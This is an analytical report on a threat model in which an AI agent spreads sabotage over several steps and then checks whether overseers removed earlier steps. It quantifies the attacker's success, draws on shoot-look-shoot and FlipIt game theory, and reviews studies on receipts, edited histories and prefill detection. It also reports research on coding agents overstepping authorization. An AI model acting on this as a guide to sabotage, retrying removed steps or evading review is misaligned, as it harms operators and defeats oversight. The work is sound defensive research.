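# Multi-step sabotage by AI agents that checks whether its earlier steps survived

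## What the attack consists of

Multi-step sabotage by an AI agent is deliberate harm that the agent spreads over several actions, so that no single action does the damage. A reviewer may undo one of these actions, or an automatic safeguard may replace it, even without recognising it as part of an attack. An agent that later checks whether its earlier steps are still in place can then give up, repeat the lost step or change its plan, rather than continue with a plan that has already failed.

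### Agents and their memory

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, step by step, on files, programs or services. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request, such as one to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request.

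The model's *context* is the text it receives at each step. It holds the user's instructions, the model's earlier messages and the tool results. The *environment* is everything outside the context that the agent can read or change, such as files and databases. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of actions and results.

The distinction between context and environment matters because a model has very little other memory of its work. Training sets the model's internal parameters, and carrying out a task normally doesn't change them. The model therefore has to rely on its context, and any stored files it can look up, for information about a step it took an hour ago. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

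Even within one session, an agent can lose part of the record of what it did, because its context has a maximum length. When a long task nears that limit, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the model summarise the history, then continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and drops redundant tool results. Agents can also write notes to a file and read them later. In one demonstration, Claude played a Pokémon game over thousands of steps and used its own notes to resume its strategy after each context reset.

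An agent can therefore be wrong about its earlier work in two ways. Someone may edit the record, so that the model reads the altered version, or change the files but not the record, so that the model reads an accurate account of files that have since changed.

### Sabotage, error and overreach

Sabotage here means harm that an agent does on purpose to the work or systems in its care, to further a goal its user does not share. "On purpose" describes the agent's behaviour, meaning that its actions work toward the harmful outcome and continue to do so when circumstances change.

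Some published definitions of sabotage are wider. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also includes damage that a model does "inadvertently". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the later Claude Mythos Preview, excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people, but includes harm that follows as a side effect of a misaligned action. The narrow sense is the useful one for an agent that returns to its earlier steps, because an agent that breaks an ordering system by mistake has no plan for the mistake to survive.

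Overreach is harder to distinguish from sabotage than error is. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) separates the two by the model's goal. In sabotage, the model acts toward goals that diverge from the user's, whereas an *overeager* model is still trying to do what the user wants but takes surprising and sometimes reckless actions beyond what a reasonable user would expect, such as rewriting a program when asked why it is slow. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same failure as overstepping a clear boundary of authorization, so lack of permission is common to both sabotage and overeagerness and cannot distinguish them.

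Overreach is also common, at least in tests. *SNARE* (2026) ran four coding agents with five models, and in about one benign task in five (19.51%) the agent did the job but also did something unauthorized. The researchers designed the tasks to elicit this behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real programming sessions. It lists overreach and operational error as separate symptoms, and found overreach more than three times as often (10.20% against 2.87%). In about a fifth of the episodes of operational error, the agent noticed the failure and corrected it unaided. A competent agent doing honest work also acts, checks the result and acts again, so this pattern is not specific to an attack.

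The narrow definition excludes damage that an agent does incidentally while pursuing something else. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the assessment that Anthropic published in August 2026, objects that a threat model centred on intentional harm overlooks such damage. This is a reasonable objection to an estimate of total risk. But the attack discussed here involves going back to redo damage after someone has repaired it, and an agent that did the damage incidentally has no reason to do that.

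### A warehouse and three changes

Suppose an agent maintains a warehouse's ordering system, and a loss occurs only if three changes to the system, A, B and C, are all present. Each change is a *part* of the attack. Only one of the eight possible combinations of present and absent parts produces the loss. The agent makes A and B, someone removes B, and the agent has not yet made C.

This arrangement is demanding for the attacker because the attack fails if any one part is missing. If each change did a third of the damage, losing B would reduce the damage by only a third, and the attacker would have less reason to check whether it was still there. Splitting up the harm helps the attacker because each part can pass for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how every step can look acceptable to a defender while the sequence leads to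 an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as well as individual actions.

### How a part disappears

A human or automatic overseer makes an *intervention* when it replaces, regenerates, cuts or reverses something the agent did. An intervention that takes out part of the attack is a *removal*, whether or not the overseer knew what that part was for. The four kinds of intervention differ in what they leave behind.

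| Intervention | What the agent's context then holds | What the ordering system then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model produce the step again before it takes effect | The new step | The new step's result, without B unless the model proposes B again |
| Replace the step with a corrected version | The corrected step, as if the model had written it | The corrected version, without B |
| Cut the step from the record only | No mention of B | B |
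| Reverse the change in the environment only | A record that B was made | No B |
| Cut the record and reverse the change | No mention of B | No B |

Cutting only the record is an intervention but not a removal, because it leaves the attack intact. *Prefill* is text that someone places in a model's context as if the model had written it, as in the second row. *Prefill awareness* is a model's ability to tell such text from its own earlier output. Models have some of this ability, so they have a second possible clue besides the state of the files.

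These are everyday operations. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can rewind the conversation and keep the files, revert the files and keep the conversation, or rewind both. After rewinding the conversation, the user can send the original prompt again. Cline, another coding agent, offers the same three choices. Its makers recommend restoring only the files when the discussion was productive but the changes broke something, because the agent can then try a different implementation while keeping the full discussion. This is sensible advice for honest work, but it also leaves the agent with a record of B after B has been removed from the system.

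Most removals would probably have nothing to do with suspicion. Tang and colleagues found that developers took over the work themselves more often after overreach (13.33% of episodes) than after any other symptom they catalogued, and they suspect that pressing an undo button is easier than describing a rollback to the agent. A developer could undo B in this way just because it seemed untidy. Anthropic warns that rewinding does not capture every kind of change and does not replace a proper version history, so an overseer may also believe that a part is gone when it is still there.

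### The loop

After the removal, the agent continues its assigned work. At some point it makes a *check*, an action that lets it learn whether an earlier step is still in place. The check can be as simple as opening the file that should contain B, and it can happen by accident if the agent reopens that file for a legitimate task. If B is there, the agent proceeds to C, but if B is missing, it can respond in three ways.

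The agent can *abort* the attack. A then stays in the system, harmless without the other steps, and the agent adds nothing more that could be found. It can *retry* by remaking B, which exposes it again to whatever removed it before. Or it can *adapt* by trying to cause the same loss with a plan that does not depend on the original B. After retrying or adapting, the agent can check again, and the cycle of acting, intervention, checking and choosing repeats.

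Without a check, the agent makes C and stops. Only A and C are then in place, so the loss never happens, and the agent has taken the risk of making C for nothing. How much a check improves the attacker's chances depends on how likely each removal is and on what the overseer does after it. A removal can set off an *inquiry*, an investigation that ends the attack, leaving no later step where the agent could use the check's result.

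The check shows the attacker that B is gone, but not whether an overseer removed it out of suspicion, a colleague deleted it while tidying up, or an automatic update overwrote it. The attacker's best response is different in each case.

### What the loop requires

Four conditions have to hold together, and a defender who takes away any one of them breaks the loop.

The agent needs a lasting goal. Anthropic distinguishes *coherent* misaligned goals, which a model would hide and pursue flexibly across many situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions and neither pursues nor hides it elsewhere. Context-dependent misalignment could be enough if the goal arises early in one long trajectory and persists until the check. If the check happens in a later session, the goal has to arise again there. Anthropic judged it very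 unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals, but said its case against context-dependent misalignment was somewhat weaker. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and Mowshowitz doubts that the distinction is very reassuring, since the narrow context might be exactly the one where a model is confident that nobody is testing it.

The agent's plan has to survive as well as its aim. To notice that B is missing, the agent needs some record that B was supposed to be there, and a summary of the context may have dropped it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained a model to do better. Both the weakness and the training would presumably affect a hidden plan as much as a user's instructions. The agent can preserve the plan by keeping notes in a file, but an overseer can read them too. An agent with no notes might still work out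 the plan again on finding A in the system, if it still had the aim and A stood out from its surroundings.

An agent that can write to the ordering system but cannot read it back has no direct way to check whether its change survived. It could watch for the loss instead, but the absence of a loss would show only that at least one of the three parts is missing or not working, which is true of seven of the eight possible combinations. If the agent can read the place where B should be, it can check B directly. Developers have good reasons to give agents tools for looking through files and records on demand, and those tools also make this check possible.

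The last condition is that the agent has time to act again. An agent whose access ends with the step itself can't learn anything it could use. This condition has become easier for an attacker to meet. OpenAI describes models that act unsupervised for hours, days or even weeks, and observes that this persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to one such model after it took unwanted actions.

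### A threat model in separate pieces

This is a threat model, an account of how an attack could go, and researchers have mostly studied its steps separately. Company assessments also split the question. Anthropic, for example, estimates separately whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, because harm requires both. This attack needs to be divided further, because the agent must form the aim, carry out the first steps, lose one of them, notice the loss, choose to continue and then succeed, and each stage depends on the one before.

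Experiments usually supply the earlier steps artificially to measure a later one. According to Lim and Neo, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute cut synthetic sabotage trajectories short and asked models to continue them. This tests whether a model will continue sabotage already under way, but not whether it would have started it. Lim and Neo had models take over real programming sessions that a different model had started. They recorded how often the models overreached, but note that they did not measure whether the models noticed that the history was not their own.

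Figures for one link therefore do not apply to the next. The one-in-five rate in *SNARE* measures overreach on benign tasks, not sabotage. A model that reliably spots a missing file has shown that it can check, but not what it is trying to achieve. Multiplying such rates would not give a sound estimate for the whole attack either, because they come from different models in different settings.

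## How much a check helps the attacker

A simple model can show which quantities matter, even without a measured success rate for the whole attack. The model below is this report's own, and its numbers are examples rather than estimates. It assumes that removals are independent, that checking has no downside for the agent, and that the agent has no deadline.

### One pass or two

Suppose the loss requires n parts, and an overseer removes each part with probability q. An agent that makes each part once and never checks whether it survived succeeds only if all n parts survive, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For the three changes to the ordering system, with q = 0.3, that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

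The agent could make every part twice without checking, which takes six attempts. If the two copies are separate, so that removing one leaves the other, a part is missing only when the overseer removes both. The chance of that is q², or 0.09, so the attack's chance of success is (1 − q²)ⁿ, or 75%.

Checking first gives the same 75% chance of success with fewer attempts. The agent makes a part, checks whether it is still there, and remakes it only if it is gone, which happens 30% of the time. This averages 1.3 attempts per part and 3.9 for the whole attack.

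The agent could also use the attempts it saves to replace missing parts. Suppose it makes up to six attempts, checks after each one, and always works on a part that is missing. It then succeeds if at least three of the six attempts survive, which has a 93% chance. The blind agent succeeds only 75% of the time with six attempts, because many of its second copies duplicate parts that had already survived.

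Decision theorists call this kind of gain the value of information, which is the best result with the information minus the best result without it. The gain can vanish if looking takes effort or carries risk. Let c be the effort and risk of an attempt, and u the effort and risk of a look. A blind second attempt takes c, whereas looking first takes u, plus c in the fraction q of cases where the part has gone. Looking first is therefore better when u is less than (1 − q)c, which for q = 0.3 means less than 70% of c. The more often the overseer removes parts, the less a look is worth, because the agent will more often have to make the second attempt anyway. Reading a file presumably takes less effort and is less conspicuous than changing it, so an agent that works on files would usually meet this condition.

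### Inquiries and false reports

So far, a removal has only forced the agent to try again. A defender can do more harm to the attack by investigating removals or hiding them from the agent. Let d be the chance that a removal leads to an inquiry, which ends the attack. Let e be the chance that a check wrongly reports a removed part as present. The agent then moves on and never returns to the missing part, so the attack fails.

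Now let the agent retry as often as it likes, and write s for the chance that it ends up with a given part in place. An attempt survives with chance 1 − q. If the overseer removes it, the agent gets another try only if no inquiry follows and the check is right, which has chance (1 − d)(1 − e). From there its prospects are what they were at the start. Hence

s = (1 − q) + q(1 − d)(1 − e)s,

which rearranges to

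s = (1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − d)(1 − e)).

The whole attack succeeds with chance sⁿ. With q = 0.3 and three parts, the results are:

| What happens after a removal | d and e | One part | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inquiry, and the check is always right | d = 0, e = 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The check misses one removal in five | d = 0, e = 0.2 | 92% | 78% |
| Half of removals lead to an inquiry | d = 0.5, e = 0 | 82% | 56% |
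| Half lead to an inquiry, and the check misses one in five of the rest | d = 0.5, e = 0.2 | 80% | 50% |
| Every removal leads to an inquiry, or the check misses every removal | d = 1 or e = 1 | 70% | 34% |

In the first row, removals only delay the attack. If an overseer undid 90% of the agent's harmful changes and did nothing else, the agent would have to make each part of the attack ten times on average, but the attack would still succeed. In the last row, the agent does no better than one that never checks.

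Investigating a removal and concealing it have the same effect because d and e enter the formula only through the product (1 − d)(1 − e), the chance that the agent can act on news of the removal. An inquiry stops the agent from retrying, and concealment keeps it from learning that it needs to. Investigating one removal in five would also limit the attack's chance of success to 78%. The two are equivalent only in their effect on whether the loss happens. After an inquiry, somebody knows about the agent and can look for A, whereas a concealed removal leaves the agent at work and A in the system.

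Concealing removals from the attacker helps less when the defender also investigates them, since a defender who investigates every removal has none left to conceal. If the check misses one removal in five, the attacker's chance of success falls by 22 percentage points when there are no inquiries, but by only about 6 when half of removals lead to one. Neither measure can push the attack's success rate below 34%, because both work only after a removal. To lower it further, the defender has to catch more parts. With q at 0.5 instead of 0.3, a single pass succeeds 12.5% of the time, and an agent that faces an inquiry after half of removals succeeds 30% of the time instead of 56%.

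Checking has a greater advantage over blind repetition when removals can lead to inquiries, because each extra attempt may be removed and investigated. Suppose half of removals lead to an inquiry, and any inquiry before the agent has finished ends the attack. Making every part twice then gives the attack a 34% chance of success, the same as making each part once. Checking whether each part survived, and remaking it at most once if it didn't, gives a 52% chance.

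Splitting the harm into more parts has a similar effect. With ten parts instead of three, a single pass succeeds only 3% of the time. Accurate checks raise that to 100% if there are no inquiries, but only to 14% if half of removals are followed by an inquiry, because each additional part creates more chances for an inquiry. An attacker that splits its work into many innocent-looking changes therefore depends more on being able to check them.

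### Where the assumptions give way

The 100% in the table assumes that each retry has an independent chance of surviving. If an automatic rule deletes anything that looks like B, it will delete the second B too. Suppose rules like that always delete 30% of parts and the rest are safe. The attack then succeeds 34% of the time however often the agent retries, and a check is useful only for deciding whether to abort or adapt. Removals of different parts may also be correlated. If a reviewer undoes everything on three days out of ten and nothing on the others, an agent that does all its work in one day has a 70% chance of succeeding in a single pass, so a check adds less.

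A removal could also make the next attempt harder. If people look more closely at a file after undoing a change in it, the chance of removal might rise from 30% on the first attempt to 60% on the second and 100% after that. The attack would then succeed 55% of the time, assuming no inquiry and no concealment.

Checking can also expose the agent. If each check had a 5% chance of doing so and ending the attack, an agent that checked after every attempt would succeed 80% of the time instead of always. The value of e here is a placeholder; experiments would have to measure how reliably a model notices that someone has changed its earlier work.

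### Shoot-look-shoot

*Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) reviews operations research on a military version of this choice, in which a marksman can fire at a target, look to see whether the shot destroyed it, and fire again if necessary. In the paper's opening example, each shot has a 0.9 chance of destroying the target. Firing two shots together raises the chance to 0.99. Looking after the first shot and firing again only if necessary gives the same 0.99 but uses an average of 1.1 shots. The 3.9 attempts come from the same kind of calculation, but this example has only one target and a higher chance of success per attempt.

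The same problem arises outside the military whenever someone wants a target to be in one of two possible states and has repeated chances to change the state and to check it. For the attacking agent, a part of the sabotage that survives corresponds to a destroyed target, and a part that is removed corresponds to a missed shot.

Glazebrook and Washburn treat the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which someone chooses an action in the current state, and the chances of each next state depend only on that state and that action. If the marksman sees the result of every shot, the state is simply which shots are left and which targets are still standing. Write V for the best total the marksman can expect from a given state. For a shot that destroys a target worth v with chance p, the expected total is

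p × (v + V with one shot and one target fewer) + (1 − p) × (V with one shot fewer).

V is the largest such total over all pairings of a shot with a target. V is zero when no shots are left, and the calculation works backwards from there.

If all shots and all targets are alike, the marksman only has to keep firing at any target still standing. The number of targets destroyed then equals the number of shots that work, up to the total number of targets. This is why six checked attempts gave 93%.

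A look can be worth much more when the shots differ. Glazebrook and Washburn give a case with two targets and two shots. The flexible shot is certain to destroy target 1 and has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 2. The limited shot has a 0.9 chance against target 1 and is useless against target 2. A marksman who takes the surest shot first destroys only target 1, because the remaining shot can't destroy target 2. It is better to fire the limited shot at target 1, look, and then fire the flexible shot at target 2 if target 1 is destroyed, or at target 1 if it isn't. This destroys 1.81 targets on average. Similarly, an agent with one spare plan that could replace either of two parts gains by holding the plan back until it has checked.

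*Checks that can be wrong.* When reports are unreliable, the marksman has only a probability that the target is still standing, and updates it after each report using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Before the agent whose check misses one removal in five looks, there is a 30% chance that B has gone. If the check reports B as present, that chance falls to 0.06 / 0.76, or 8%, which is why the table shows 92% rather than 100%.

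How much a second check helps the attacker depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If they are, and the agent moved on only after two favourable reports, the attack would succeed 95% of the time instead of 78%. Glazebrook and Washburn's updating rule makes a similar assumption, that each report depends only on the target's present state. That assumption suits a noisy sensor, but it would fail if a defender showed the agent the same false copy of a file every time, and the second check would then add nothing.

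They also work out when a look is worthwhile. In one example the target is worth 64, a look costs 8, and the marksman has a strong shot (cost 8, misses half the time) and a weak one (cost 3, misses 80% of the time). If the target is certainly standing, the best policy is to fire one of each, look, and repeat until the target has gone, at an average cost of 31.67. If the chance that it is still standing is below about 23%, the marksman should stop. A little above that, one weak shot without a look is best, and above about 26% it is better to look first. The marksman therefore doesn't need to look when the answer is nearly certain, and an agent that is confident B survived would have little reason to go back to it.

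When a shooter has a limited number of salvos, the best policy is to hold back some fire early, to avoid wasting it on targets already destroyed, and to use everything left in the last salvo. An attacker running out of time would likewise stop checking whether its earlier steps survived and just duplicate them.

Glazebrook and Washburn mostly add up the value of the targets destroyed, but the warehouse attacker gains nothing from two parts out of three. Maximising the total can conflict with getting every part. In one of their examples, the shooter has two shots left and the second target is very probably destroyed already. Firing both shots at the first target maximises the expected number of kills but makes it impossible to destroy both targets.

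Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, study the chance of clearing every threat by a deadline, an objective closer to that of the three-part attack. In their model, a commander has a fixed number of interceptors per round and learns which threats are left only at the end of the round. If the threats are equally hard to stop, the best policy is to spread the interceptors evenly over the remaining threats. If one of two threats is harder to stop, a more distant deadline makes it better to concentrate the first round's interceptors on the harder threat.

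Suppose that in the warehouse model there are no inquiries, and that after each round the agent learns which parts are missing and can remake them all in the next. Its chance of having all three parts is 34% after one round, 75% after two, 92% after three and 98% after four. Assuming no deadline therefore exaggerates the danger only when the agent has very little time.

The analogy is weaker on the defender's side, because the target in the basic problem is passive and nothing corresponds to an inquiry. Glazebrook and Washburn mention one variant that comes closer, in which the target returns fire if the marksman fails to destroy it. Someone can also remove a part of the sabotage a week after the agent has checked it, whereas a destroyed target stays destroyed.

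### FlipIt

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, built a game around control that keeps changing hands. They had in mind intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time, and resources such as passwords and secret keys. An attacker and a defender each have a button. Pressing it costs something and gives that player control of the resource until the other one presses. Neither can see the other's presses. A player finds out who held the resource only by pressing, so the look and the shot are one action, and a player who presses while already in control has wasted the cost. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

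The game has three levels of feedback. At the lowest, a player learns nothing useful from a move and might as well plan every move in advance. With *last-move* feedback, a player who moves learns exactly when the opponent last moved. With *full history*, the player learns about every move so far. An agent's tools might offer similar feedback. A file's last-modified time resembles last-move feedback, and a complete version history resembles full history.

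Regular timing is dangerous when an attacker has last-move feedback, meaning it can learn when the defender last acted. If a company resets a password every thirty days, an intruder who learns the date of the last reset can predict the next one and break in again right after it. If breaking in takes about as much effort as resetting the password, the intruder can control the account almost all the time.

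Random timing removes this advantage if the gaps between the defender's moves follow an exponential distribution. The chance of a move in the next hour is then the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing when the last move happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that an attacker with last-move feedback can do no better against such a defender than to move at regular intervals, which it could do without feedback.

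An attacker doesn't need to know the defender's schedule beforehand. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) trained a program by trial and error (reinforcement learning), giving it only the times of its own last move and its opponent's last known move. When the opponent moved at regular intervals, the program learned to move immediately after each of those moves. It settled on the same strategy that a player without feedback would choose when the times between the opponent's moves were exponentially distributed.

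Regular timing can still be the better defence against an attacker who gets no feedback. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, gives a numerical example in which the attacker knew the defender's general strategy but learned nothing during play. At the same average rates, the attacker's net benefit was 0.265 against exponential timing and only 0.047 against regular timing. If this carries over to code review, irregular reviews are worth the inconvenience mainly where an agent can find out when the last one took place.

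In basic FlipIt, a player can check who has control only by moving, but van Dijk and colleagues note that passwords are an exception. An intruder can find out whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, a low-effort test the paper calls a *probe*. An owner who resets the password does not learn whether anyone had stolen it.

Pham and Cid (2012), in *Are We Compromised?*, work out when such a check helps. They had in mind a defender who wants to know whether an intruder is in the system, but the game is symmetric, so the result applies to the attacker too. At regular intervals, a player can either move blindly or check and move only if they have lost control. If a check takes no more than a quarter of the effort of a move, checking is always at least as good as moving blindly. If it takes as much effort as a move or more, it never helps.

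Between those limits, whether checking helps depends on how often the opponent moves. Let k be the cost of a move and u the cost of a check, both measured in days of control. Checking first is better than moving blind when the opponent moves no more than 2(√k − √u)²/k² times a day. With k = 1 and u = 0.5, that means an opponent who moves less often than about once every six days. Most blind moves against a slow opponent are wasted, so checking first lowers the total cost, whereas most checks against a fast opponent would only confirm that a move is necessary. The same reasoning limited how much a look was worth in the warehouse example.

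When both sides check, no pair of fixed rates is stable. Each side can gain by changing its rate in response to the other's, so a defender could not choose the right frequency of checks once and keep it.

FlipIt assumes two players competing for a resource, but an overseer who deletes B while tidying up may not know there is a contest. Moves in FlipIt always succeed, so the game has no counterpart to q, and the defender can retake the resource but cannot expel the attacker. The attacker stops only when playing no longer benefits it, which the defender can bring about by moving often if each move takes it much less effort than it takes the attacker. This repeated contest better describes an agent that needs its changes to last, for example to keep a loss running for months, than one that needs them to coincide once.

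### Several parts at once

Laszka and colleagues extend the game to several resources. In their AND version, the attacker controls the system only while it holds all of them, as in the warehouse. In the OR version, holding any one of them is enough.

Suppose the attacker remakes each of the three parts once a day on average, the defender resets each part equally often, and both act at exponentially distributed intervals. If both sides treat the parts separately, the attacker holds each part half the time and all three together 12.5% of the time. If the attacker instead remakes all three together, its share doubles to 25%, though it remakes each part no more often. If the defender also resets all three together, the attacker's share rises to 50%.

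A defender facing an attack that needs every part therefore does better to review the parts separately and at unpredictable times. Removing one part breaks the attack, so removing three at different times breaks it three times. If any one part is enough for the attack to work, the defender has to remove them all, and a simultaneous sweep is better. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect can't simply follow either rule. The formulas also assume that players get no feedback during the game, whereas an agent that could check would remake only the missing parts.

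Many attacks would presumably fall between the two versions. In *Threshold FlipThem*, the attacker tries to control as many of the resources as possible. In the warehouse example, with q at 0.3 and no checks, an attack succeeds 34% of the time if it needs all three parts, 78% if it needs any two, and 97% if it needs any one. Perfect checks and unlimited retries can add at most 66, 22 and 3 percentage points respectively. An attacker with a redundant plan therefore gains little from checking, so interfering with its checks does little for the defender.

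Later versions of the game more closely resemble an agent working on an assignment. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan, 2024) gives the players a signal of who is in control and a fixed number of time steps, and has them contest a network of connected systems instead of a single resource. But players in these games are still scored at every step according to the system's state. An attacker that needs A, B and C together for only a moment has an easier task. If it holds all three 12.5% of the time, in short, scattered stretches, it scores poorly in FlipThem, but the first stretch is enough to cause the loss.

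## What an agent can learn about its earlier steps

An agent can check whether step B survived by reading the record of the step in its context or by looking in the ordering system. The two normally agree. If an overseer changes only one, they disagree, and what the agent can conclude depends on which one the overseer changed.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, built their experiments around this distinction, which they call the record and the world. The experiments used ordinary tasks and honest mistakes rather than sabotage. The record includes *receipts*, the messages that software returns after an action to report whether it worked. A receipt may no longer be accurate once someone has changed what it describes.

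### The four cases

| | B is still in the ordering system | B has gone from the ordering system |
|---|---|---|
| **The context still records B** | The sources agree. The agent can go on to C. | The agent remembers making B. If it looks, it finds that something has undone the change. |
| **The context no longer records B** | The agent doesn't remember making B. If it comes across B, it can't be sure whose work it is. | Neither source shows that B ever existed. The agent is in the same position as before it made B. |

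The agent gets clear news of a removal only when the context still records B and the ordering system no longer contains it.

When B is missing from both, the agent may still make it again. If the plan to make A, B and C survives elsewhere in the context, the agent will see that A is done and B apparently not started, and will make B as if for the first time. The overseer then gets another chance to catch B, and because the agent hasn't checked whether its first attempt survived, it has no reason to give up or to be more careful than before.

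If B survives but the record of it doesn't, the agent could make an unnecessary second copy of B. It could also mistake B for a colleague's work, or infer from A and B what someone was planning.

### A step missing only from the files

An agent has the most information when an overseer restores the files but keeps the conversation, as users of Claude Code and Cline can do. Its context still contains the plan, the reason for B and the confirmation that B was carried out, so it only has to read the file to find that B is gone.

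But the agent has to look, and agents often seem to trust a receipt without checking it. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which an agent writes programs to carry out a user's request. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They set the receipt to show either success or failure, and independently set the database to its state before or after the change. A model then took over and tried to finish the task.

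When the change was missing, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 45% of tasks if the receipt truthfully reported failure and 28% if it falsely reported success (results pooled across both models). The false receipt presumably led them to build on a change that wasn't there. They still finished some tasks, perhaps because they found and repaired the gap, or because the task didn't need the change.

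False reports of failure also reduced task completion. When the change was present, the models completed 49% of tasks with a truthful receipt and 38% with one falsely indicating that nothing had happened. Across eight models from four companies, the value of a success receipt depended on whether the change was present, and this effect was statistically significant at the study's chosen threshold in six of them.

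Trusting receipts is normally sensible. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 database changes that reported success had taken effect. A saboteur that expects someone to undo its work has more reason to check again, so the 17-point loss is not an estimate of how often such an agent would miss a removal. The loss does show that an agent can fail to check even when it is able to. Failing to check has the same effect on the attack as a check that wrongly reports B as present.

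### A step missing from the record

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), explains why editing the record is so effective. The agent's software sends the whole trajectory to the model again at every turn, so if an overseer cuts a step once, it is missing from everything the model reads afterwards. Providers store some of the model's calculations on earlier text to save work, but they can reuse these only up to the first changed word. The model has to process everything after that point again, so it has no copy of the old version to compare with the new one.

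A turn usually contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. If the agent first set out its plan in the turn that made B, cutting that turn also removes the plan. The agent then has no indication that B should exist or that C was due next. If it set out the plan when it made A, the plan survives. Cutting only the tool call and its result would leave the reasoning in place, including any plan in it.

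Agents can often still do ordinary work after losing part of their history. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted parts of the history of two coding agents, both running on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 9,400 attempts at real programming tasks. When they left the two latest turns intact, 37 of 42 comparisons showed no statistically significant fall in the number of tasks solved. Deleting all the older reasoning text usually made little difference.

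An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning would probably find a hidden sabotage plan harder to resume than an ordinary coding task. For the coding task, it can still read the assignment in its context and the half-finished program in the files. Nobody has assigned the sabotage, and the files contain only its innocent-looking parts. Unless the agent kept notes, its earlier reasoning may be the only record of what those parts are for. The same model could still form the same plan again, which the experiment doesn't address.

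The coding agents did worse without their tool results and often fetched them again. The share of file reads that repeated an earlier read rose to as much as 7.5 times its normal level. A defender who cuts a file's contents from the agent's record may therefore send the agent back to that file, where it can discover that B is missing. In this study, however, each deletion left a short note in its place, so the agents could tell that something had been removed.

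An agent can notice an edit when other text in its context contradicts it. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers corrupted the working notes of an agent that treated those notes as authoritative. Right after planning, the agent accepted the false notes because it had no evidence yet that contradicted them. Later in the task it often, but not reliably, noticed the corruption because the conversation still contained a second account of the work. Discarding the conversation to save space removed that safeguard. A saboteur should likewise find an edit to its plan hardest to notice early on, before it has written much that refers to the plan.

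Correcting only the record can also harm honest work. In their other experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 situations in which an agent filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, had entered a wrong value. They rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in place. The model that took over then got 44% of the next entries right, compared with 50% when the error was left visible. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised the score to 66%, from 51% with an empty note. In the warehouse, an overseer who corrected the record but not the ordering system would leave B in place and make an honest agent less likely to repair it.

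### Text the agent did not write

If the overseer replaces B with a corrected version, there is no gap for the agent to find, because the context shows a harmless step that appears to be the agent's own and the ordering system matches it. An agent that still has its plan can see that this is not the step it intended. Without the plan, its only clue is the text of the step. A model's ability to tell inserted text from its own is called prefill awareness, which Lim and Neo did not measure.

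Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured prefill awareness with trivial material because a model might reject harmful text for being harmful, without any idea of who wrote it. They compiled 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They asked the model each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions.

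The researchers then inserted text in the model's name. About half of the insertions argued for the option it preferred and half for the other one. They did this in three ways:

- they began the model's reasoning for it and broke off in mid-sentence;
- they began its answer for it, again breaking off in mid-sentence;
- they added a complete earlier answer to the conversation and asked the model for its final choice.

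The researchers measured two reactions. *Resistance* meant that the model moved away from the inserted position, with or without commenting on it. *Detection* meant that the model said some of the text was not its own when the researchers asked afterwards whether anyone had inserted any of it.

Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the opposing insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those in its answer and 9% of the fabricated earlier answers. It never denied having written its own text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the first two, detecting 89% and 66%, with few false alarms. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost nothing.

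Resistance and detection often occurred separately. When given a fabricated earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases. In only 4%, it detected the insertion but went along with the fabricated answer. When it missed the insertion, it sometimes said it had reconsidered an answer it took to be its own.

Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the insertion, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose nearly fivefold, but its resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended much more on whether the insertion argued for or against the model's preference.

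An agent could therefore undo an overseer's correction without suspecting that there had been one. If it still preferred the harmful version of B, it might take the corrected step for its own mistake and write the harmful version again. A preference for indie games is weak evidence about a plan to sabotage a warehouse, however.

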